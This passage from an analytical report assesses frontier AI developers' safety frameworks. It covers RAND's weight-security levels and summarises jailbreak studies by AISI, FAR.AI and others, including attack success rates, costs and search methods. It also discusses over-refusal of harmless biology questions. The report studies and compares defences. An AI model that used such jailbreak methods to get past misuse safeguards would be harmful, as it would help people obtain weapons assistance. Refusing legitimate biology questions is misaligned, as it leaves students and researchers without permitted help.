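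Written promises still matter, because some laws now build on them. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. This gives companies a reason to tighten their practice but also to promise less, since a vague promise is hard to break. A low score may partly reflect the caution of a company's lawyers. Stelling and colleagues reply that commitments are meant to create this legal exposure, because a commitment that nobody can enforce does not make a company accountable.

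The study also measures whether a provision is present, not how good it is. A company can score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that no model ever reaches it, or for hiring auditors even if they do poor work. The imaginary company at the ceiling would have many provisions in writing, but it might still be unsafe.

The best provisions also may not all be compatible. Naver leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee, while the Anthropic policy in the study leaves them to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so no company can do both. It could instead adopt OpenAI's arrangement, which lets the board reverse management's decisions and scores as high as Naver's. Most of the other provisions, such as a retesting schedule and an anonymous reporting line, do not conflict. But their burdens add up, and a company that could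 easily adopt any one of them might have better grounds to object to adopting them all at once.

### How far to trust the scores

Other readers of the same documents have reached different conclusions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an unscored comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists nine companies whose policies address how often to evaluate a model. Three of them, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, got 0% for evaluation frequency in the SaferAI study. METR checks whether a policy covers the subject at all, while SaferAI looks for a regular schedule, preferably with reasons. That difference does not fully explain the scores, because 0% is supposed to mean that the framework does not mention the subject.

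Scores on nearly the same criteria have also changed over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gave OpenAI 30% for its coverage of known risks, while the study gives it 63%. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, so both rounds should have covered the same text. Much of the increase comes from OpenAI's score for explaining which risks it leaves out, which rose from 10% to 50%. When scores change this much, the one-point gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI and between Meta and Google DeepMind are not meaningful. Because a document either includes a board committee or doesn't, the difference between 0% and 90% on that criterion is much more reliable.

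There is also a conflict of interest, disclosed in a footnote: SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then came third. The framework has the only strong score for a management risk committee (90%) and the best score for outside audits (also 90%). Leaving G42 out lowers the ceiling only from 54% to about 52%, so the conflict matters more for G42's rank than for any conclusion about the industry.

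### Frameworks replaced since the study

The study describes documents that several companies have since replaced. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause development regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. The Future of Life Institute lists a new framework from Meta, dated 7 April 2026, and an update to Google DeepMind's, dated 17 April. OpenAI's and xAI's 2025 versions were still current in early June.

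Some of the changes concern the weakest items. Meta now looks for new kinds of risk before a model's release, and Google DeepMind says it will keep assessing whether further areas pose severe risks. The effect of Anthropic's changes on its score is harder to predict. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular public reports on the risks of its models, which the company aims to have outsiders review. It also separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Under SaferAI's method, Anthropic would probably gain points for the reports and lose some for the weaker promises.

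Nobody seems to have published full scores for the new versions on the study's percentage scale. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded them on SaferAI's four dimensions, but gave each company only one letter grade. They ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas the study scored Meta one point higher. The institute also mentions that SaferAI had updated its own ranking by July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives no score. It welcomes the risk reports but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

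A new peer ceiling could be lower than the current one. Anthropic alone set the best score on several criteria, including 100% for how often it tests its models, so the ceiling would fall if it weakened one of those provisions. Every other company would then appear closer to the best practice of its peers without having improved. For judging what is practicable, it makes more sense to keep the old provision as the benchmark, unless the company that gave it up can show that it was ineffective or cost far more than expected.

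## Measuring the protection of model weights against published security levels

In SaferAI's study, the best of the developers' written provisions were much stronger on guarding models against theft than on preventing misuse. But a written provision does not show which thieves the protection would stop. To assess that, critics use the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. No developer has reached SL5. Whether that counts against the industry depends on which levels a company could practicably reach.

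A developer that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without these controls. Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that the thief can also strip out the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

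Using a stolen model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. Leaks are also permanent. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked, with the models coming from Meta and Mistral.

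### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Many involve little or no hacking, such as bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's equipment or breaking into a building. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned the defence against each method to the lowest security level at which the attackers scored above 1.

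| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
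| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights even while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on who supplies hardware and software |

The levels also require more and more independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

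RAND gives no dates by which a company could reach each level. It notes that many organisations already have many of the measures, especially at the lower levels, and that cost and effort rise steeply at the higher ones. In 2024 it considered SL5 not yet possible. Some of the work might take years, and the full set of measures would probably need help from the national security community.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company that lacks the SL4 measures therefore falls short of a standard that the experts dispute.

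RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Suppose a thief has two independent routes to the weights, each with a 30% chance of success. (The figures are invented.) The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.3) = 51%.

Closing the first of the two routes lowers the risk from 51% to 30%, a drop of 21 points. Closing the second then lowers it to zero, a drop of 30 points. So the second measure is worth more once the first is in place. A company that weighs each measure separately, while other routes stay open, will undervalue all of them. It is fairer to apply the test of reasonable practicability to a package of measures, which is roughly what a security level is.

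The list of measures also becomes outdated, because RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024 and hackers have gained much better AI tools since. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, offensive hacking drove more of the changes in Anthropic's latest risk report than any other subject, and the changes extended to the appendix on weight security. A company that completes the 2024 list for SL3 may no longer be able to stop the criminals SL3 is meant to stop.

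### What the companies claim

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their strongest models might help people make biological weapons. Each also commented on how well it guarded the weights.

| Developer | Its claim in 2025 | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams | States and sophisticated insiders |
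| OpenAI | It had "sufficiently minimized" the risk | Which attackers it had in mind |
| Google DeepMind | It had put SL2 in place | Criminal syndicates and insiders, whom SL2 does not cover |
| xAI | Security good enough to stop a motivated attacker who is not a state | States, and any supporting evidence |

Anthropic's claim was the most specific, but it fell short of SL3. Its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, although SL3 should stop attackers such as a disgruntled engineer with that access. Anthropic added the exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard, which suggests it could not have met the earlier version in time.

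Anthropic has since changed its policy. According to the newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version requires protection against insider threats. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to SL4, but this does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself. A company's admissions of error are more credible than its praise of its own security, and Anthropic admitted to errors in its security and other processes in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with that model, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

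Google DeepMind's plans were modest for a company with such resources. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, points out in the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. It reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, though it has since updated its framework. These targets are minimums, and Google's actual security may well be better. Thiergart says that most people regard Google as one of the leaders in security, but she also recalls that one of its engineers walked out with more than 500 documents on chip design, a kind of theft that SL2 is not meant to prevent.

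Nevo found no commitment to any concrete security measure or benchmark in OpenAI's framework, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. That framework was still in force in early June 2026. OpenAI may do much more than it promises, but outsiders can't tell from the framework.

The best-known outside estimate comes from a talk Thiergart gave on 30 May 2025. She thought most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few might have started on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. Her estimate is informed, because she co-leads a task force that includes security staff from these companies. But it is weak evidence of where any particular company stands now, because she presented it as her own impression, did not say which company was at which level, and has not published a newer estimate in the year and a half since.

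Her statement that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, is more telling than the estimate. RAND's list for SL2 already rules this out. If she was right, at least one developer had not fully implemented SL2 in mid-2025, and fixing this required no new technology.

### Secrecy and the lack of certificates

Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, because that would help a thief. But they could disclose which attackers they aim to stop, who tested the defences and when, and whether they fixed the problems the testers found. RAND includes outside reviews at SL2 and, at SL3, simulated attacks by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code. A company that has reached SL3 should therefore already have a test report whose conclusion it could publish. None of the four seems to have backed up its 2025 claim in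 this way.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. The reports Anthropic publishes include sections on weight security, which a reviewer could question. However, reading a company's account of its security is a much weaker test than trying to break in.

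Nobody can officially certify that a company has reached SL3. RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and a company can achieve equal protection with somewhat different measures. A critic's claim that a company is "below SL3" is therefore less precise than it sounds, and so is a company's claim to have reached SL2. Critics make a stronger case when they name a missing measure, such as keeping weights off laptops.

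NIST, the American standards agency, has drafted guidance on securing AI data centres. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the draft calls for several layers of security, including encryption, strict access management and sometimes complete separation from outside networks. Once the guidance is final, auditors would have an official document to check a company against.

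### SL3 is within reach

Other industries already use most SL3 measures. Banks and defence contractors watch for dishonest employees, require two people to approve sensitive actions and hire outsiders to test their systems by attacking them. RAND's list for SL3 also includes NIST SP 800-171, an American standard that government contractors already use to protect sensitive information.

RAND's newer companion study supports the view that SL3 is practicable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation. The researchers think that frontier developers can probably begin on the first three levels today, and that the third is likely to be achievable without an unusual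 corporate structure. Each level for insights includes the measures for weights at the same level, so a company that can start on SL3 for its insights can also start on SL3 for its weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that SL3 would still place noticeable limits on how people work. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen employees to have access to the weights, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. A company can avoid much of the problem by giving researchers a software interface that lets them work with a model but not copy it.

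A company also cannot buy SL3 as a ready-made product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that existing standards do not adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. It adds that the usual monitoring methods may not be able to handle the amount of data moving through an AI data centre. Solving these problems takes good engineers and some money, but does not seem to require a scientific breakthrough.

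Whether SL3 is required also depends on the model. RAND does not say which models need which level, and a model that could do little harm in a criminal's hands would not justify SL3. The four companies in the table above had all said that their models might help someone make a biological weapon. For a company that believes this, the cost of SL3 is hardly in gross disproportion to the benefit of preventing criminals or a disgruntled employee from taking the weights. A company with such a model that is still below SL3, and is not working towards it, has little excuse. If Thiergart's estimate is roughly right, only some firms would fall short by this standard, since others were already well on the way to SL3.

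### SL4 has to be judged measure by measure

It is less clear that SL4 is practicable. RAND says that at this level a company can no longer trust ordinary hardware, or software alone, at the most critical points. It may have to change how it builds data centres and accept a significant loss of convenience and productivity. Thiergart, however, thinks only SL5 requires industry and government to work together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some measures at the fourth level might need government help too, but they are writing about protecting ideas, which are spread across many people and documents and so require wider restrictions on daily work than weights do.

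One of the main SL4 measures is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for the top level, reports that by March 2026 commercial AI chips offered it to varying degrees, but with gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, still relied on a protected area in the computer's ordinary processor, and the makers did not promise protection against physical attacks. These gaps are relative to SL5, so they do not explain why a company aiming for SL4 would not use the technology at all.

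Limits on how fast data can leave are more controversial. Some of RAND's experts considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Given this disagreement, a company could reasonably try the limits on a few systems first.

Other SL4 measures are much simpler. A company can ban phones and other devices near the machines that hold the weights, have its own staff regularly try to extract the weights, and give its security team the authority to refuse compromises on security. These measures mainly take staff time and cause inconvenience. A developer with a very dangerous model probably falls short if it leaves them out, even if it could not practicably reach SL4 as a whole. Whether a company should have to take the more burdensome measures while its competitors do not is a separate question.

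### SL5 and the work that takes years

Thiergart and colleagues have written the most detailed account of what SL5 would involve. Their draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and was published that May by the SL5 Task Force, which aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a developer activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft contains 43 controls in ten groups, written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that a company has to plan years ahead, and it does not estimate how many years each one would take.

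The drafters assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. They propose a network with no connection to the outside world, containing even more isolated areas for the weights. Only code that the company has tested and approved can run in those areas. Nobody may be alone in the rooms that house the network.

The design also includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave, which works because the weights are so large. The time a thief needs is simply

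size of the weights ÷ permitted rate.

At one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, and at a tenth of that rate about 230 days. One megabyte can hold well over 100,000 words of plain text, so researchers could still get plenty of written results out. These figures are only an illustration, since the draft does not set a limit. The method fails if the outputs add up to as much data as the weights, as they might for a product with millions of users.

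The network described in the draft has no publicly accessible parts, so a company could not use it to serve the public. The draft is written for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Any other developer would have to count lost sales as part of the cost of SL5. RAND says more research is needed before a company can offer a model to customers at this level, and Thiergart lists the same problem as an open question.

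Thiergart and colleagues also do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model, or whether suitable chips will be available in time. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. He expects full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks they are unlikely to be built without US government support. So although every developer is below SL5 today, this does not prove that any of them has left out a practicable measure.

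A developer can still be at fault for not preparing. Chip makers have to build in security features before they finalise a design, so a customer that asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later generation of chips. Building a shielded facility from scratch is also much easier than converting a finished data centre. A company could tell suppliers what it will need, choose suitable sites and start designing a vetting programme at very little cost compared with SL5 itself. These early steps are practicable now, and they keep open an option that the company could not quickly recover later.

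Some companies have already stated the risk in their own forecasts. The drafters note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, which is about when SL5 could first be ready if work starts now. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of the project it hosts, predicts that on the current path AI will be automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5. A company that expects such a system in two years and has not begun preparing to protect it can hardly say that the need was unforeseeable.

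It is unclear whether any company is in that position. The draft's acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though the drafters say this does not imply endorsement. At least two leading developers therefore know which work has to start early. There is no public information on what they have ordered or built. If none of them has started, the whole industry would be falling short.

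The complaint that tight security slows research is strongest at this level. Thiergart, who wants developers to be able to reach SL5, accepts that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce their productivity too much. She adds that American security clearances take too long and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. To limit the slowdown, the draft allows researchers to run experimental code without full review, provided it runs in confined environments away from the weights. Nobody has yet measured how much time this would save.

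### Companies that publish their weights

RAND's scheme leaves out models that anyone can download, such as those from Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, because there is no point in guarding a copy of weights that are already public. A low security level therefore does not count against these companies for their published models.

Developers that publish their models' weights still need to protect them before release. A company may find during testing that a model is too dangerous to publish, but withholding it works only if nobody has already stolen the weights. These developers also need to protect any stronger models they keep for themselves.

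RAND also says that the decision to publish a model should depend on whether its risks justify controlling access. Publishing the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon gives criminals and foreign states what they would otherwise have to steal. Better security would not prevent this, so a critic would have to show that the company could practicably have withheld the model or removed the dangerous ability before publishing it.

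## Interpreting attacks that get past the misuse safeguards of leading models

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers still has to control what the model does for the people who use it. Its misuse safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate programs, called classifiers, that block suspicious requests or answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. (Models that leave their test environments unprompted are a different problem.)

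Jailbreaks, which critics often cite as proof of negligence, are stronger evidence that a company could practicably have had a better safeguard when the attack was easy or other companies' models withstand it.

### Every system broke, but some took much longer

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, attack the safeguards of leading models, often in partnership with the models' developers. By December 2025, they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbreaks reliably produced answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

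AISI also found progress. It tested how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's safeguards took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. In its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government acknowledged that every system remained open to some kind of bypass but described "huge strides".

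The 40-fold figure compares just two models, which AISI does not name, in one of the most heavily defended domains. Progress elsewhere was much smaller. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and most systems were easier to break outside biology. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so more capable models are not automatically safer.

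In late November 2026, AISI still listed no second edition of the report. But in February it had announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more favourable picture of two companies. It tested four models on harmful requests in five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

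The researchers assembled 1,500 candidate attacks by combining known components. Software chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500. The researchers first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed that round, they tried it on the full set of 72. Automated graders judged the answers.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
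|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6% to 77% against Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It made no difference to the Anthropic and OpenAI results, and the two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack.

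Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the attack based on the model's responses until it works. They considered these attacks especially effective against well-defended models but too expensive to run at the scale of their study.

### What zero successes rule out

Finding no jailbreak in 1,000 attempts does not prove that none exists. Suppose that a share *p* of all the attacks in the pool would work. The chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

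p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

If all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For the 500 expert-guided attacks the limit is 0.6%, though that figure reflects one tester's choice of attacks more than any wider population of attacks.

The result shows a real difference between the models. Gemini's rate of 1.8% has a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.8%, well above 0.3%. But the pool contains over 100 million possible combinations, so even a rate of 0.3% would leave about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the pool, not to adaptive ones.

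The automated grading adds another uncertainty, because it missed 24% of the answers that human reviewers judged successful, and 33% in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The real effect is probably smaller, since a strong attack may produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise. Even with this grading, the expert-guided search recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. Random search found none against any of the four models, but this is only weak evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have good biology safeguards.

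The missed answers matter less for Anthropic and OpenAI. Human reviewers read 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two of the companies' slightly older models, and found no successful jailbreaks after rechecking the disputed cases.

### How a success rate becomes a cost

FAR.AI's headline prices come from a simple division:

average cost of finding a jailbreak = average cost of trying one attack ÷ share of attacks that work.

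Based on the published figures, trying one random attack cost about $3.65 for Grok 4.5 and $5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These attacks worked 6.3% of the time on Grok and 1.8% of the time on Gemini, so each successful attack cost an average of about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. Most of this difference comes from how often attacks worked rather than from what the companies charge for using the models.

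This division is impossible when no attack succeeds. FAR.AI instead assumes about three successes per 1,000 attacks, the most that the rule of three allows, and calculates the attacker's average cost. Its more elaborate model assumes that the attacker needs only one jailbreak, tries each candidate on a few requests, and then tests the promising ones on about 100 requests for reliability. In this model, a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 outside biology, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581.

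FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold is less solid than the counts, because the $58 and the $14,000 come from different calculations. The $14,000 floor hardly changes when the attacker skips the cheap first screen, although skipping it raises Grok's median cost from $164 to $925. The floor therefore seems to include the cost of testing every candidate in full. If Grok's attacker also tests every candidate in full, the cost is $719 to $954, and the gap shrinks to about 15-fold or a little more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap shrinks to between two- and sevenfold.

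The floor also depends heavily on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried only 100 attacks and found none that worked, the floor would have been about a tenth as high. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 floor in biology as the two stronger models, because random search found no working attacks on them there either. The prices cover fees for using the models but not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit. They are useful for ranking the models, and the ranking stayed the same under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried, but they do not show what a terrorist would pay.

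### Why the two findings are compatible

AISI's experts could spend hours on one system and invent a new attack for it, while FAR.AI tried many ready-made attacks without adapting them to the model. A system can resist many ready-made attacks and still be vulnerable to one that a skilled attacker develops for it. The two groups also tested different models, since AISI's report covers releases up to October 2025.

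Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported at the start of July that in over 99% of cases a new classifier blocked the Fable 5 jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its result applies to the version with the new classifier.

Other tests count an attack as successful more easily, and they find more failures. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July study in which researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Their success rates were as high as 88%. A model can fail this test by answering a few of the requests, even if it has no universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's sense.

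### Results for newer models

All four companies have released newer models since FAR.AI's test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
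| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Small success rates add up when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and nobody closes the account, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts if 2.9% of attempts succeed, and after 11 if 6.2% do. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, but these figures agree with AISI's finding that no system is immune. So do the results of a public contest that Gray Swan ran in late November with 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% of the time against the easiest.

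Companies also change the safeguards on models they have already released. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 hazardous and harmless biology questions, asked without any jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous questions rose from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google had added or tightened a classifier. The rate for xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% in early October 2026 to about 80% a month later.

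Any finding about a company's safeguards therefore needs a date. FAR.AI's results are good evidence about safeguards in July 2026, but they don't show that xAI or Google DeepMind still lags by the same margin in December. Gray Swan's figures suggest that Google's newer model is still easier to break than OpenAI's, by a factor of about four for chemical weapons and two for biological ones.

### When another company's model holds

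FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on publicly described defences that several developers already use. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found attack of the kinds FAR.AI lists can reliably make it give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues name specific defences, so a company can answer the accusation. They recommend monitoring a model's hidden reasoning and internal signals for signs of a harmful answer, filtering requests and answers independently, training the model to put the company's instructions above the user's, and testing it against combinations of attacks. Anthropic released a model with layered defences of this kind in May 2025, and OpenAI followed in July. xAI and Google DeepMind had about a year to do the same before FAR.AI tested them.

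Developers could also have foreseen the attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that the components of some successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories.

This argument has some weak points. FAR.AI wrote both the test and the standard, and no regulator has adopted either. FAR.AI cannot see inside the companies, so it infers that the extra layers explain the difference between the models. Its own account also suggests that the strongest defences took more than a year of testing and improvement, so a competitor could not have copied them in a week. But AISI independently attributes most of the variation to company effort, and two of the four companies already bear the cost. That makes it hard for xAI and Google DeepMind to argue in July 2026 that the cost was grossly disproportionate, so the test is fairly strong evidence that some firms fall short.

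The case against DeepSeek is simpler. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported getting past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain it tested. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. AISI points out that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from downloaded copies, but DeepSeek could still have blocked a known attack on its own service.

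None of this counts against Anthropic or OpenAI. Since neither model broke, FAR.AI's test provides no evidence that every firm lags behind its peers.

### A jailbreak is not yet a harm

A model's answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. AISI makes this caveat about its own tests, and Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers they obtained were accurate. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, introduces a preprint on how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. For the test of reasonable practicability, the number of jailbreaks does not measure the reduction in risk, because someone also has to attempt an attack, get useful help, and succeed with it where they would otherwise have failed.

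Some evidence supports the middle step. In an AISI study, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that used only the internet. A written protocol is still far from a weapon. But in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Given that judgment, the company can hardly dismiss a universal jailbreak as harmless.

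Attackers can also switch models. If Claude refuses and Grok gives equally good help, strengthening Claude's filter prevents little harm, but strengthening Grok's could prevent more. Fixing a weak model helps most when the others are already secure, so the shortfalls of xAI and Google DeepMind are more serious than a simple count across the four companies would suggest.

### Filters that turn away legitimate users

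A developer could stop nearly every jailbreak by refusing all questions about biology, but students, doctors and vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool. The problem is severe because malicious requests are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches nearly all the malicious requests but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would block about 1,000 harmless requests for each malicious one it stopped.

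Some evaluators now also measure whether models refuse harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, giving more weight to the refusals. If the index counted only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

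In practice, safeguards can block many harmless questions. In late October 2026, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37% of the harmless or borderline biology questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. Grok 4.7 answered nearly all of them. A week later, Claude answered 57% and still refused about 99% of the hazardous questions, so Anthropic was able to remove many of the unnecessary refusals without an obvious loss of protection. But SecureBio asked its questions plainly, and the filter may have become easier to trick with disguised ones.

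Anthropic says the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless uses as a safety margin, though with fewer mistakes than those on Fable 5 at launch. It offers Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, to customers it has vetted. Vetting lets a company filter the public version strictly without shutting out every researcher, although a student or a small laboratory may not pass the vetting.

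The burden on users counts against a safeguard in the test and could make a very crude filter grossly disproportionate, but it does not excuse a company for leaving a known attack unblocked. It is a stronger argument in cyber security, where defenders and attackers often make the same request, than for biological weapons, where AISI expects fewer legitimate uses to complicate safeguards.

### When every model breaks

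AISI's universal jailbreaks are weaker evidence of negligence than FAR.AI's, even though they affected every company. If the best-funded teams cannot stop an expert who has a day to work, perhaps nobody yet knows how. To establish that the whole industry falls short of what is practicable, a critic has to name a safeguard that no developer uses and show that it would work.

The increase in attack time from 10 minutes to seven hours shows that investment had been strengthening safeguards, so the industry had probably not reached the limit of what was achievable when the first of the two models came out. It does not show that the next improvement will be as cheap. A record of what each improvement cost and how much longer attacks then took would help to settle this, but neither AISI nor FAR.AI reports what the stronger defences cost.

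Quick repairs also provide some evidence of what was practicable. Anthropic's classifier against the Fable 5 jailbreak shows that a defence was practicable once the company knew about the attack, but it doesn't show that the company could have foreseen the attack.

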